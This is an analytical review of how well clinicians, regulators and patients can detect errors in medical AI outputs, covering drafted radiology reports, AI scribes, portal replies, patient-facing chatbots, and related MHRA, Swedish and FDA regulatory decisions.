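Radiologists still have some independent evidence outside the image. An earlier scan may show the same lesion, or a patient's weak left arm may cast doubt on a normal-looking brain scan. A radiologist who doubts the image can ask for a slower scan with full measurements. But many scans are done to look for disease that has not yet caused symptoms, so there may be nothing to prompt that doubt. Repeating all of those scans would lose the time that the software saved.

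A manufacturer's instructions probably cannot enable a radiologist to detect this kind of fault, although the AI Act expects users to be able to detect anomalies. These errors have to be found in testing, before the radiologist opens the image.

### Drafts read beside the scan

The same radiologist is much better able to judge a drafted report, because a finding such as "no fracture" can be checked against the X-ray. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a workflow in which the draft arrives within about three seconds, and the radiologist pastes it into the reporting software and edits it there. The radiologist can still read the X-ray first, but starting from the draft is the quickest way to finish.

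The drafts are good enough to tempt radiologists to rely on them. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* covers a Korean study in which seven thoracic radiologists accepted more than 85% of a model's chest X-ray reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, reports a larger comparison, in which readers judged that a finding had been missed in 18.5% of ratings of model-written reports and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' own reports. Such a draft is about as reliable as a colleague's report, so a radiologist who checked it properly could improve on both.

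*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test in live care. Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists in a 12-hospital American system used a model's draft reports for 11,980 X-rays, mostly of the chest. The researchers compared these with the same number of X-rays that the same radiologists had read before they started using the model. Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, but did not change among radiologists who did not use the drafts.

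Colleagues who did not know which reports had started as model drafts then reviewed 800 reports, half from each period, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. The radiologists had edited the drafts rather than simply signing them, making about 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for a typical chest X-ray and about 63 for other parts of the body.

This is encouraging, but it does not show how often radiologists caught errors in the drafts, because Huang and colleagues did not count the faulty statements in the drafts or how many of them survived into the final reports. A review of 800 reports could also miss a small rise in serious errors, especially as the reviewers agreed only moderately. Radiologists could choose when to use a draft, and they may have chosen easier cases. There were 17 later corrections with drafts and 16 without, but an error is corrected only if somebody notices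 it.

The study does include examples of faulty drafts. The team also used the model's reports to search 97,651 X-rays for unexpected pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. The radiologists' final reports contained 33 cases that met the criteria for an urgent alert, and the system had flagged 24 of them. In eight of the other nine, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the model's text stated that there was no significant one. A radiologist working from those drafts would have had to contradict a confident sentence based on a faint line in the image. The count excludes cases that both the model and the radiologist missed.

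### Measuring the errors that get through

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) ran a pilot with three readers and 20 chest CT scans. GPT-4 drafted the reports, and the team put one to three errors into half of the drafts. The readers took a median of 435 seconds with a draft and 573 seconds with a standard template. The final reports contained an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38 without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

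With 30 reports in one group and 29 in the other, the pilot could have missed a substantial difference in either direction, and it does not give the share of planted errors that the readers caught. Several of its authors work for a company that develops radiology AI. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not it was correct. It therefore highlighted an invented nodule but not a missing one, for which the draft kept the template's normal wording. Omissions are harder to check anyway, because a radiologist can check an invented finding by looking where the draft places it, but can rule out an omission only by searching the whole scan.

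For *RadMatch (2026)*, a method for grading radiology reports automatically, four radiologists marked errors in another set of reports, each with a known number of planted errors. In reports with five to seven planted errors, they marked 4.2 on average. That is between 60% and 84% of the planted errors, or less if some of the marks were for other things. False alarms were rare, with only three errors marked in 32 readings of reports that had none planted. These radiologists had been asked to look for errors, which is a different task from reading a normal day's scans. They also judged 71% of the invented findings to be clinically insignificant, although the researchers had meant every planted error to be significant.

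Radiologists often disagree about what needs correcting. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting (2025)*, three radiologists made 369 corrections to reports written by AI. More than one of them made the same correction in only 74 cases (20%), compared with about 15% for reports written by people. This is probably partly because some corrections were matters of taste, and partly because each radiologist missed problems that the others found. Under either explanation, one radiologist's signature is a weak guarantee that a draft is right.

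### Where the saved time comes from

Two experiments, each with five radiologists, show how much a model's draft report can speed up reading. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes one in which reading time for a chest X-ray fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds with a draft. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, reports that the readers also became better at finding some abnormalities. For example, they detected 90.8% of cases with a widened space between the lungs, up from 84.3%. The corresponding author worked for the model's developer. Still, a draft can point out things a radiologist would have missed, and a hospital that refused drafts for fear of their errors would lose this benefit.

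The other experiment followed radiologists as they got used to the drafts. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* says that, over 756 chest X-rays, reading time fell from 25.8 seconds at the start to 19.3 at the end, and the share of drafts that radiologists approved without any change rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. Unless the later X-rays happened to be easier, these shifts came from the radiologists rather than the drafts. The researchers found no clear effect on the accuracy of the final reports, but they called for studies of whether long exposure to the drafts changes what radiologists will accept.

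Typing less is a harmless way for radiologists to save time, but looking at the images less may not be. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, a small study in which three radiologists received suggested text as they wrote, measured only writing time. The average saving of 7.8% was not statistically significant, though it reached 27% for radiologists who accepted the most suggestions. Report quality stayed stable, so accepting more suggestions may have been sensible in this study.

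Other evidence suggests that people do look less. The systematic review that reported the reading times also covers a study of 18,680 chest X-rays read with AI that looks for abnormalities but does not draft reports. The AI shortened reading only when it had found nothing, from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. Most of those X-rays were probably normal, but any abnormalities the AI missed were also among them and got the shorter look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers in the mammography experiment with eye tracking spent less time looking at cancers when the AI had not marked them, even though they had the image in front of them throughout.

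### Cognita's breakthrough designation

Models that draft radiology reports are moving towards the American market. In March 2026, the FDA reportedly gave Breakthrough Device Designation to Cognita Chest X-Ray, which writes a preliminary report for a radiologist to review and finalise (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). It is reportedly the first generative model in radiology to receive the designation.

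The designation gives a company closer contact with FDA during development and priority when the agency reviews its application. FDA grants it before deciding whether the device is safe and effective, and it does not allow the company to sell the device. Citing preliminary internal figures, the company says that radiologists worked 18% more efficiently with Cognita and that detection of various findings improved by 16% to 65%. These figures do not measure how many of the model's wrong statements radiologists leave in.

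### The same stroke with either device

Suppose a patient has a small stroke deep in the brain. If the drafting model leaves it out of the report, it is still visible on the scan. An experienced neuroradiologist who searches the area will probably find it, a trainee might not, and neither will if they sign the draft after a glance. If the reconstruction model has erased the stroke from the image, neither will see it, however long they look. The expert's remaining advantage is knowing when the patient's symptoms do not fit the image, which also depends on evidence from outside the device.

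A hospital can address the first case by protecting the time radiologists have to look at images. Radiologists could spend the 29 seconds that Huang and colleagues measured on a second look at the X-ray, or a manager could use that time to add patients to the list. In the second case, extra reading time would help very little.

The two devices can also work in sequence. If the reconstructed scan is missing a stroke, a model that drafts a report from it will write that there is none. The radiologist compares the draft with the image and finds that they agree, but both depend on the same incomplete measurements.

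## Clinicians approving notes and messages drafted by a model

A family doctor who doubts a drafted consultation note cannot check it as easily as a radiologist can check a drafted report against the scan, because the patient has left. About 40% of Britain's general practitioners reportedly use a system that listens to consultations and writes the notes, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use generative AI in clinicians' inboxes.

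### How a conversation becomes a note

A note-taking system, often called an AI scribe, records and transcribes the consultation. A language model then condenses the transcript into a note, usually under standard headings such as the history of the illness and the plan. Some products also draw on the patient's existing record, for example to draft a discharge letter. The clinician reads the draft, edits it and signs it into the record.

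A patient writes to the clinic through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical record. The software gives the message to a language model, sometimes with facts from the record, and the model drafts a reply. The clinician can then send the draft, edit it or ignore it.

Errors can enter at each step. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a clinic whose scribe software works in Dutch, includes a draft in which pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, became *plantenzorg*, which means plant care. The heart drug nebivolol became a statement that the patient reported no fun. A clinician is unlikely to sign either by mistake, because both are obviously nonsense. If the software transcribes one plausible dose as another, a clinician could miss the error more easily because the sentence looks normal.

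*For the record*, a review of these systems in dentistry and wider healthcare, separates transcribing a conversation from turning the transcript into a note. A transcript only has to be faithful to what people said, but writing a note requires deciding what is clinically relevant and what can safely be left out. When drafting the note, the model can attach true information to the wrong person, invent something, or omit something that mattered. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, give examples of each from the University of California, Davis. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan, and a third left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue.

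*Beyond human ears* points out that an AI scribe limited to sound cannot record a patient's body language or visible distress. It also misses anything the doctor finds on examination but does not say aloud.

A model that drafts replies often lacks information too, and it may write a complete answer anyway. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study that used 146,000 real portal conversations. The drafts frequently skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. If a patient doesn't mention how long a fever has lasted, a doctor can ask, but a draft that gives advice without asking is based on a guess.

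### What memory can settle

A doctor can catch some of these errors from memory. For example, a doctor who has just treated a painful ankle knows whether they recommended aspirin. Errors in small details are harder to catch. One draft at Davis included an instruction to have blood drawn in a week, but the doctor had recommended having it drawn a week before the follow-up visit. By the next morning, the doctor may need the recording or transcript to check such a detail.

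The recording contains only what people said. If a patient gives the wrong dose of a long-term medicine and the scribe writes it down accurately, the note will match the recording but still be wrong. The doctor would have to open the chart to find the error. Replies to patients depend on the chart even more. In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the draft told a patient that no test results were available. A doctor is unlikely to remember whether each patient has results, but can check the chart in a few seconds.

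Relying on memory is the quickest of these checks, but memory fades. The physicians at Davis typically assessed their drafts about four hours after the visit, probably after seeing other patients. Replaying a 15-minute consultation takes 15 minutes, which could cancel out the time the scribe saves. If the clinic does not keep the recording or transcript, the doctor cannot check the wording.

### Why omissions are harder to notice

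As with drafted radiology reports, omissions are harder to catch than invented details. To find a missing symptom, the doctor has to recall the conversation independently and compare it with the draft, which is much of the work of writing the note.

Missing information does not by itself make a drafted note look wrong, because a good note leaves out most of what people said. For example, a patient who comes in about her knee might mention in passing that her stools have been black, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. A draft that covers only the knee would still look complete.

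Omissions are also common. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care and found deleted words or omissions in the output of all six.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty replies

Biro and co-authors tested how well doctors check drafted replies in a 2025 simulation, which Medical Economics describes. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained planted errors:

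- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 65% of the doctors. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four errors.

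Editing a draft evidently does not ensure that a doctor has checked it. If at least 65% of doctors missed an error and at most 45% sent that draft unedited, then at least 20% edited it but left the error in. A hospital that used edits as a measure of careful review would have counted those doctors as careful reviewers.

The messages the doctors were answering presumably contained the signs of a blood clot and of ketoacidosis, so a doctor could have caught those errors by reading the message independently, without a recording or chart. Most doctors still missed them, which suggests that having the evidence was not enough when they also had a finished answer. The ketoacidosis draft left out the urgent possibility, and 15 of the 20 doctors (75%) missed the error. That is not much worse than the lowest miss rate for any of the errors, 65%, and four drafts are too few to measure whether omissions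 are harder to catch than other faults.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 had sent at least one message with an error, doctors' impressions are poor evidence that their checking works. However, all 20 worked from drafts, so the simulation does not show how many would have missed the same danger signs when writing the reply themselves.

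Doctors seem warier in live use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of drafted replies. In the real-world pilots among them, clinicians seldom used the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed edits. Drafts also tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, which gives the doctor more to check. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the Dartmouth team likewise found drafts could add editing work. Low uptake limits the harm from bad drafts as well as the benefits of drafting. Uptake will presumably rise if developers make drafts more convenient.

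### Errors and edits in everyday notes

In the pilot at Davis in July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. They rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it.

| Type of error | Drafts with the error | Drafts in which it risked serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Information left out | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Invented information | 11.5% | 2.5% |
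| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no reported fault, but 5.3% contained at least one error that risked serious harm. If the sample was typical, the scribe produced about 400 drafts with such errors in two months. Taylor and colleagues measured errors in the drafts, not in the signed notes, so their study doesn't show how many of these errors physicians failed to correct.

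The physicians relied on their own knowledge of the visit and did not systematically compare the notes with the recordings. They could report an omission only if they noticed it, so the 18% excludes anything the scribe left out and the physician had forgotten. The figure may be too high in another respect, because the survey asked about information the physician would have included, and some of that was trivial. Definitions also affect the rates reported in other studies. According to *Beyond human ears*, some studies find hallucination rates of only 1–3%, but one study may count only factual inaccuracies while another includes inconsistencies and omissions.

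The scribe's vendor also measured how much physicians had changed 960 of the notes. The median change was 9% of the words, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Many of those may have needed no changes, given how many drafts had no reported fault. Physicians varied widely in how much they edited, from an average of 1.9% of the words for one to 69.3% for another. Specialty and writing style account for some of this variation, but how carefully a note is checked may also depend heavily on which doctor the patient sees.

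*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions of 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders for them, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medication, while only 7.2% involved tone or the degree of certainty. In one example, a clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy medicine to 500 mg. Clinicians therefore mostly edited clinical content, though some edits added details that nobody had said aloud rather than correcting errors. The study included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it cannot show how often they sign a faulty draft unchanged.

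*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that clinicians often either edit extensively or use the AI scribe only for the sections they consider reliable. Limiting its use is a sensible form of oversight because it leaves clinicians fewer errors to catch and doesn't depend on constant alertness.

In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, clinicians considered the scribe safe as long as they checked each note before submitting it. The evidence came from clinicians auditing their own notes, and a clinician who misses an omission when signing a note may well miss it again in the audit.

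### The AI Airlock workshop

Britain's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs the AI Airlock, a programme that examines real products to work out how to regulate medical AI. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes an online workshop on hallucinations, held on 28 February 2025 with clinicians, regulators, researchers and companies. The document is not a formal statement of policy. MHRA calls the event a simulation, but the document reports only a discussion and one case study, with no exercise in which clinicians tried to find errors in drafts.

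The case study was SmartGuideline, a program that answers clinicians' questions about treatment. It retrieves passages from a database of British guidelines, and a language model writes an answer based on those passages and cites them. In 333 tests, reviewers found no major hallucinations, compared with 6 in 80 tests of GPT-4o without the database. But in 35 tests (10.5%), SmartGuideline replied that it lacked information that was available, which GPT-4o never did. The developer later revised the program to reduce these omissions.

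Participants concluded that stricter safeguards against made-up content can lead to more omissions, and that an omission can be just as harmful if the clinician does not know about it. SmartGuideline's omissions were fairly safe because a clinician who receives no answer knows to look elsewhere, whereas a scribe can leave out a symptom without any sign that it is missing.

Some of the proposed safeguards would work without an alert clinician. Developers could ground answers in verified sources, track model versions, and monitor whether the hallucination rate stays below a threshold set before approval. The group also suggested combining automated checks with human ones. Other proposals, such as confidence scores, references and user training, help only if the clinician uses them well.

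Some participants proposed three levels of risk. They put clinical documentation and summaries in the middle level, where a person would have to monitor the model closely. They put "patient engagement" in the lowest level, which seems too low if it includes replies like those in Biro's simulation.

MHRA acknowledges that even experienced reviewers may miss errors, and that current risk frameworks do not account for how well users can detect hallucinations. Yet it calls human involvement a major part of reducing the risk. The workshop relied on clinician review for drafting tools without proposing a minimum detection rate for the reviewers.

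### When a draft is not a device

MHRA's guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026) explains when a scribe counts as a medical device in Great Britain. The test is whether the manufacturer intends the scribe for a medical purpose, as in EU and American law. MHRA regards transcribing or summarising a consultation, suggesting codes for conditions that somebody named, and drafting a letter as administrative tasks. In all five of its examples of products that are not medical devices, a clinician reviews the output.

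These products fall outside device law because they have no medical purpose, not because somebody reviews them, although the review helps make their purpose look administrative. One of MHRA's examples of a device is an agent that saves transcripts without a clinician's review and then orders tests on its own. This agent differs from the exempt products in both respects, so the example does not show how MHRA would treat a scribe that saved its own notes unreviewed but ordered nothing.

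The reasoning is circular. A drafting tool seems low-risk because a clinician will correct it, and because it seems low-risk, device law does not require the manufacturer to show that clinicians do correct it. When announcing the guidance, MHRA (2026) said that clinicians remain responsible for reviewing and verifying what these tools write. The American exemption for decision support has a similar weakness, though it requires that the professional can review the basis for the advice.

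Advertising can also determine whether software counts as a medical device. MHRA describes two scribes with identical functions, both of which only summarise conversations. Only one is a device, because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". The distinction makes some sense, since a doctor who believes the claim may rely on the summary more. But a missing symptom is equally dangerous in either product, and the manufacturer can avoid device regulation by making more modest claims, without improving the summaries.

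### Sweden's stricter classification

Sweden's Medical Products Agency has taken another view under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation. In early 2026 it began inspecting AI scribes, including one that Tandem Health had placed in Class I, the lowest risk class. Tandem Health's *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe* (2026) summarises the preliminary report, in which the agency found that the product belonged at least in Class IIa. A notified body has to assess products in that class before sale.

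The Regulation puts software in Class IIa or higher if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. According to Tandem, the classification depends on whether people use the note in later care, regardless of whether the clinician decides before or after signing it. The agency tested the product with simulated consultations and found that it inferred and structured clinical information as well as transcribing speech. Tandem's risk file listed delayed diagnosis as a possible result of misinterpreted information.

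This reasoning avoids the circularity because it is based on the next person to read the note. A hospital doctor who opens it three months later was not at the consultation, so they cannot check the note against memory. They will reasonably assume that the colleague who signed it had checked it.

Tandem published its summary before the agency released its final report. Tandem also acknowledges a commercial interest, since it obtained Class IIa certification on 21 May 2026 and would benefit if competitors had to do the same. However, other evidence suggests a wider shift. The Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that scribes were often not considered devices if a doctor confirmed their drafts. Authorities now seem to be moving towards treating scribes as devices that need outside assessment, though the debate continues.

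The classification also determines whether the AI Act's oversight rule will apply, because a device that needs a notified body counts as high-risk. Under the more lenient reading, assuming that a doctor reviews every draft therefore helps exempt the product from the rule meant to make that review effective.

European device law also applies in Northern Ireland, so if the Swedish view prevails, the same scribe could be a Class IIa device there and ordinary office software in England.

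### The case for leaving scribes outside device law

Software is not a medical device just because doctors find it useful. The MHRA gives the example of software that reproduces a medical text, which a doctor might consult when making a diagnosis. Doctors already write notes from memory or dictate them, and device law does not require anyone to check those notes. An AI scribe could make mistakes and still produce better notes than a tired doctor typing at the end of the day.

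There is some evidence that AI drafting tools help clinicians. *For the record* reports that notes written by AI score well for organisation and thoroughness, and that reviewers often prefer them. At the cardiology clinic with the Dutch scribe, documentation time fell by about 30% per visit in a first evaluation, and doctors made more eye contact with patients. Delaying these tools would therefore delay these benefits. MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, expects the guidance to speed up the adoption of lower-risk products.

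Regulating AI scribes as medical devices would not guarantee that anyone tests how well clinicians catch errors in the drafts, because European law sets no detection rate for them to meet. But it would require someone other than the clinician to look for the product's faults before and after it goes on sale.

The case for exemption is stronger for transcripts than for summaries and discharge letters. A clinician can check a transcript line by line against the recording, but a discharge letter may combine a conversation with years of records, and checking it for omissions would mean going through both. The MHRA still exempts both kinds of product. Tandem's certification suggests that a scribe can reach the market under stricter rules, although the company was already preparing for Class IIa at the time of the inspection, and a smaller company might struggle.

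British law may still change. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that all 44 recommendations published by a national commission on medical AI in September 2026 have been accepted. They include closer monitoring of products in real use, which could show how many errors remain in signed notes if the new framework covers scribes.

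## Patients using a medical chatbot on their own

A doctor approving a drafted reply has medical training and can open the patient's chart, while a patient who asks a chatbot the same question at home usually has only the answer. Riddle (2026) reports in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* that technology companies are releasing products designed for health consultations and that AI is becoming important in many people's medical decisions.

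Regulators have approved few of these products. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching the last mile?*, cite a count of 1,055 customised health chatbots, none of which had approval under European, American or Australian device rules as of September 2024. About 59% posed as medical experts, for example by using "Doctor" or "Nurse" in their names. Even when a chatbot is an approved device, EU law does not require anyone to teach the patient who buys it how to oversee it.

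### What a patient can judge

Patients are the best judges of some parts of a conversation. They know where it hurts and when the pain started, so they can correct a chatbot that has confused the left knee with the right. They can tell whether the software misheard them if it shows or repeats what it heard. They also know whether they could live with a treatment plan. For example, someone who stopped taking a medicine last year because it made them sick can say they would stop again.

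Diagnosis, urgency and dose are harder for patients to judge, because their own experience usually doesn't settle them. A person with a sudden, severe headache can describe it accurately and still not know whether it is a migraine or bleeding around the brain. A person told to inject 24 units of insulin when 20 would have been right cannot feel the error, at least until their glucose falls. There are exceptions, such as someone who has managed diabetes for thirty years and recognises a strange dose at once.

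A chatbot's answer about how urgently a patient needs care also depends on facts that only the patient can supply. A patient who doesn't know that a stiff neck matters may not mention it, and checking that the chatbot understood what they said won't reveal the omission.

### Members of the public with three language models

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people make medical decisions with a chatbot's help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

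The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, who imagined themselves as the patient in one or two scenarios. Some were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest were a control group and could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

When the models received the full scenario and worked alone, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

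Part of the loss happened before the model answered. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, apparently because participants often gave them too little information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the information the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

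Participants also discarded correct suggestions. In each group using a model, a relevant condition came up in at least 65.7% of conversations but appeared in fewer than 34.5% of final answers. Participants therefore kept a relevant suggestion about half the time at best.

Participants were also poor at choosing between the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Someone choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants' judgement added very little (in terms of signal detection theory, their sensitivity was close to zero).

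In a study by Bean and colleagues, two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to a model in very similar words. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Each participant saw only one answer, so neither could notice the contradiction. Other mistakes were easier to notice. When a model recommended calling Australia's emergency number, someone in Britain could easily spot the error. Participants also steered conversations away from errors, so lay people can manage some faults.

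The participants were healthy people acting out a written case, which could bias the results in either direction. Real patients can answer a follow-up question by feeling their own neck, and have more reason to take care. But they don't start with a page listing the relevant symptoms, and they may be frightened or in pain.

All three models are also several generations old. Newer ones may do better, but more medical knowledge alone would not have helped much with naming conditions, because the models already did that in almost 95% of cases on their own. Most of the improvement there would have to come from asking better questions and presenting answers in a way people can use. The models had more room to improve on urgency, which even the best one judged correctly only 64.7% of the time.

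A manufacturer could not establish this improvement with the usual tests. Bean and colleagues gave the models exam questions on the same topics as the scenarios. In 26 of 30 comparisons, the models scored higher on these questions than they did with participants, and the exam scores were largely unrelated to the results with people. The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted those of real people. This is a problem for FDA's idea of assessing devices partly through benchmarks, since a chatbot could pass them and still fail with its users. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers concluded that current language models were not ready for direct patient care.

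### Ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 300 people to rate answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers, and a language model had written the rest. Physicians had labelled the model's answers as high or low in accuracy.

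Participants could not effectively tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate ones as about the same.

Lay readers seem to have rated inaccurate answers somewhat lower, so they may notice a little of the difference. This would rarely help a patient at home, who sees one answer and has nothing to compare it with. If that answer is inaccurate, it will look about as trustworthy as one from a doctor. The ratings don't measure what people do, though, and someone who trusts an answer may still call a clinic.

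Chatbots often advise people to see a doctor if they are unsure. These results suggest that people who read a wrong answer may not feel unsure, so this advice will miss many of those who need it. The results also support the FDA's suggestion that a function may carry more risk when patients use it.

### UpDoc and a misheard glucose reading

UpDoc, a prescription phone app for adults with type 2 diabetes, calculates insulin doses from a clinician's plan, so neither the patient nor a language model chooses the dose. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the clinician first enters a plan that includes the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing or speaking, and the software then calculates the next dose.

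FDA cleared the UpDoc app on 23 December 2025 after finding it substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin dose calculator. One of the main differences is that UpDoc lets patients speak or chat, while d-Nav takes readings from a keypad or a linked meter.

The company announced the clearance on 25 June 2026. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA clears first LLM medical device*, the company describes UpDoc as the first cleared medical software to use large language models that talk to patients. FDA's public documents do not mention a language model and refer only to a "Conversation Service". Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cautions that the announcement might concern a newer version than the one in those documents, although IntuitionLabs treats them as the same product.

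If they are the same, the fixed calculation prevents the language model from inventing a dose. Innolitics argues that the greatest risk is then that the model extracts the wrong facts from what the patient says or passes them on incorrectly.

Suppose a patient's meter shows 115 mg/dL before breakfast. The patient says "one fifteen", but the app records 150. If the target range is 80 to 130, which FDA gives as an example, the recorded reading is too high, even though the true one needs no action. Software that correctly follows the clinician's plan could then raise the insulin dose, and too much insulin can push glucose dangerously low.

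The 510(k) summary published with the FDA's clearance letter (2025) describes several features that could prevent this error, expose it or limit the harm.

| Feature | Effect when the app records 150 instead of 115 |
|---|---|
| Linked glucose meter or sensor | Prevents the error, because the patient doesn't have to say the number |
| Glucose log in the app | Shows 150, which the patient can compare with the meter |
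| Limit on dose changes | Keeps the increase to 20% by default, but doesn't reveal the error |
| Symptom reporting | Can change the dose or lock the app once the patient feels unwell |
| Automatic request for a clinician's review | Responds to repeated dose decreases, whereas this error causes an increase |

A linked meter is the strongest safeguard, but it is optional. Without one, the patient may still catch the error by checking the log before injecting. The clinician can see the same log, but it won't show that the meter read 115.

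One misheard reading might do no harm. FDA lets the company change how many readings the software averages, so the software presumably averages readings already. If it averaged three readings and the other two were 115, the average would be about 127, which is still within the target range.

Repeated errors are more dangerous, for example if the app regularly mishears a patient because of their accent. Three increases of 20% would take an insulin dose of 20 units to almost 35, unless the clinician had set a lower maximum. Depending on the type of insulin and the clinician's plan, the increases could be as little as three days apart.

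Patients can notice some mistakes more easily than others. If the app records a blood sugar reading of 160 as 60, it may tell the patient to eat something sweet, which will seem odd to someone whose meter shows a high reading. If it records 60 as 160, the patient needs that instruction but doesn't get it, and nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

The simplest check would be for the app to repeat each number and wait for the patient to confirm it before calculating a dose. The patient can do this well because they can check the number against the meter. Neither of FDA's documents describes such a step, but the app may have one. Innolitics includes confirmations in its reconstruction of how the product probably works.

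FDA's evidence for clearance included software tests and usability studies, but no clinical study. The usability studies found that representative patients and clinicians could carry out the critical tasks without errors that would compromise safety. FDA does not report how often the app misheard a number or how often patients noticed. For future changes, FDA requires data imported from other sources to match manually entered values exactly. That standard is realistic for a meter's data feed but would be hard to meet with speech recognition.

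Innolitics traces the product to a randomised trial at Stanford University that tested a voice-based AI system for managing insulin and ended in December 2022. The company first spoke publicly about using large language models in 2024, so the trial may be weak evidence of how reliably the current software interprets what patients tell it.

UpDoc's division of work is still sensible. A clinician decides on the treatment, tested software does the arithmetic, and the patient only has to check facts they know or can read from a meter. Few chatbots that answer open-ended medical questions could divide the work this clearly.

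Some products reach patients before a regulator has authorised them. Limbic, a mental health technology company, markets Unpacked this way under a pilot. A pilot can reveal faults that earlier testing missed, but patients will not complain about wrong advice that they believed. Clinicians could find some of it by regularly reviewing a sample of conversations.

### A physician watching every AMIE conversation

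*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) did not rely on patients to notice errors. It tested AMIE, Google's conversational system for diagnosis, at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms, then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician.

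Seven physicians, all certified in internal medicine, shared the work of supervising. Each patient shared their screen over a video call, and one physician watched the whole conversation with camera and microphone off. The physicians had instructions to interrupt if they saw any of the following:

- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the conversation
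- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

After each chat, the physician spoke to the patient, answered concerns and corrected any errors they had noticed.

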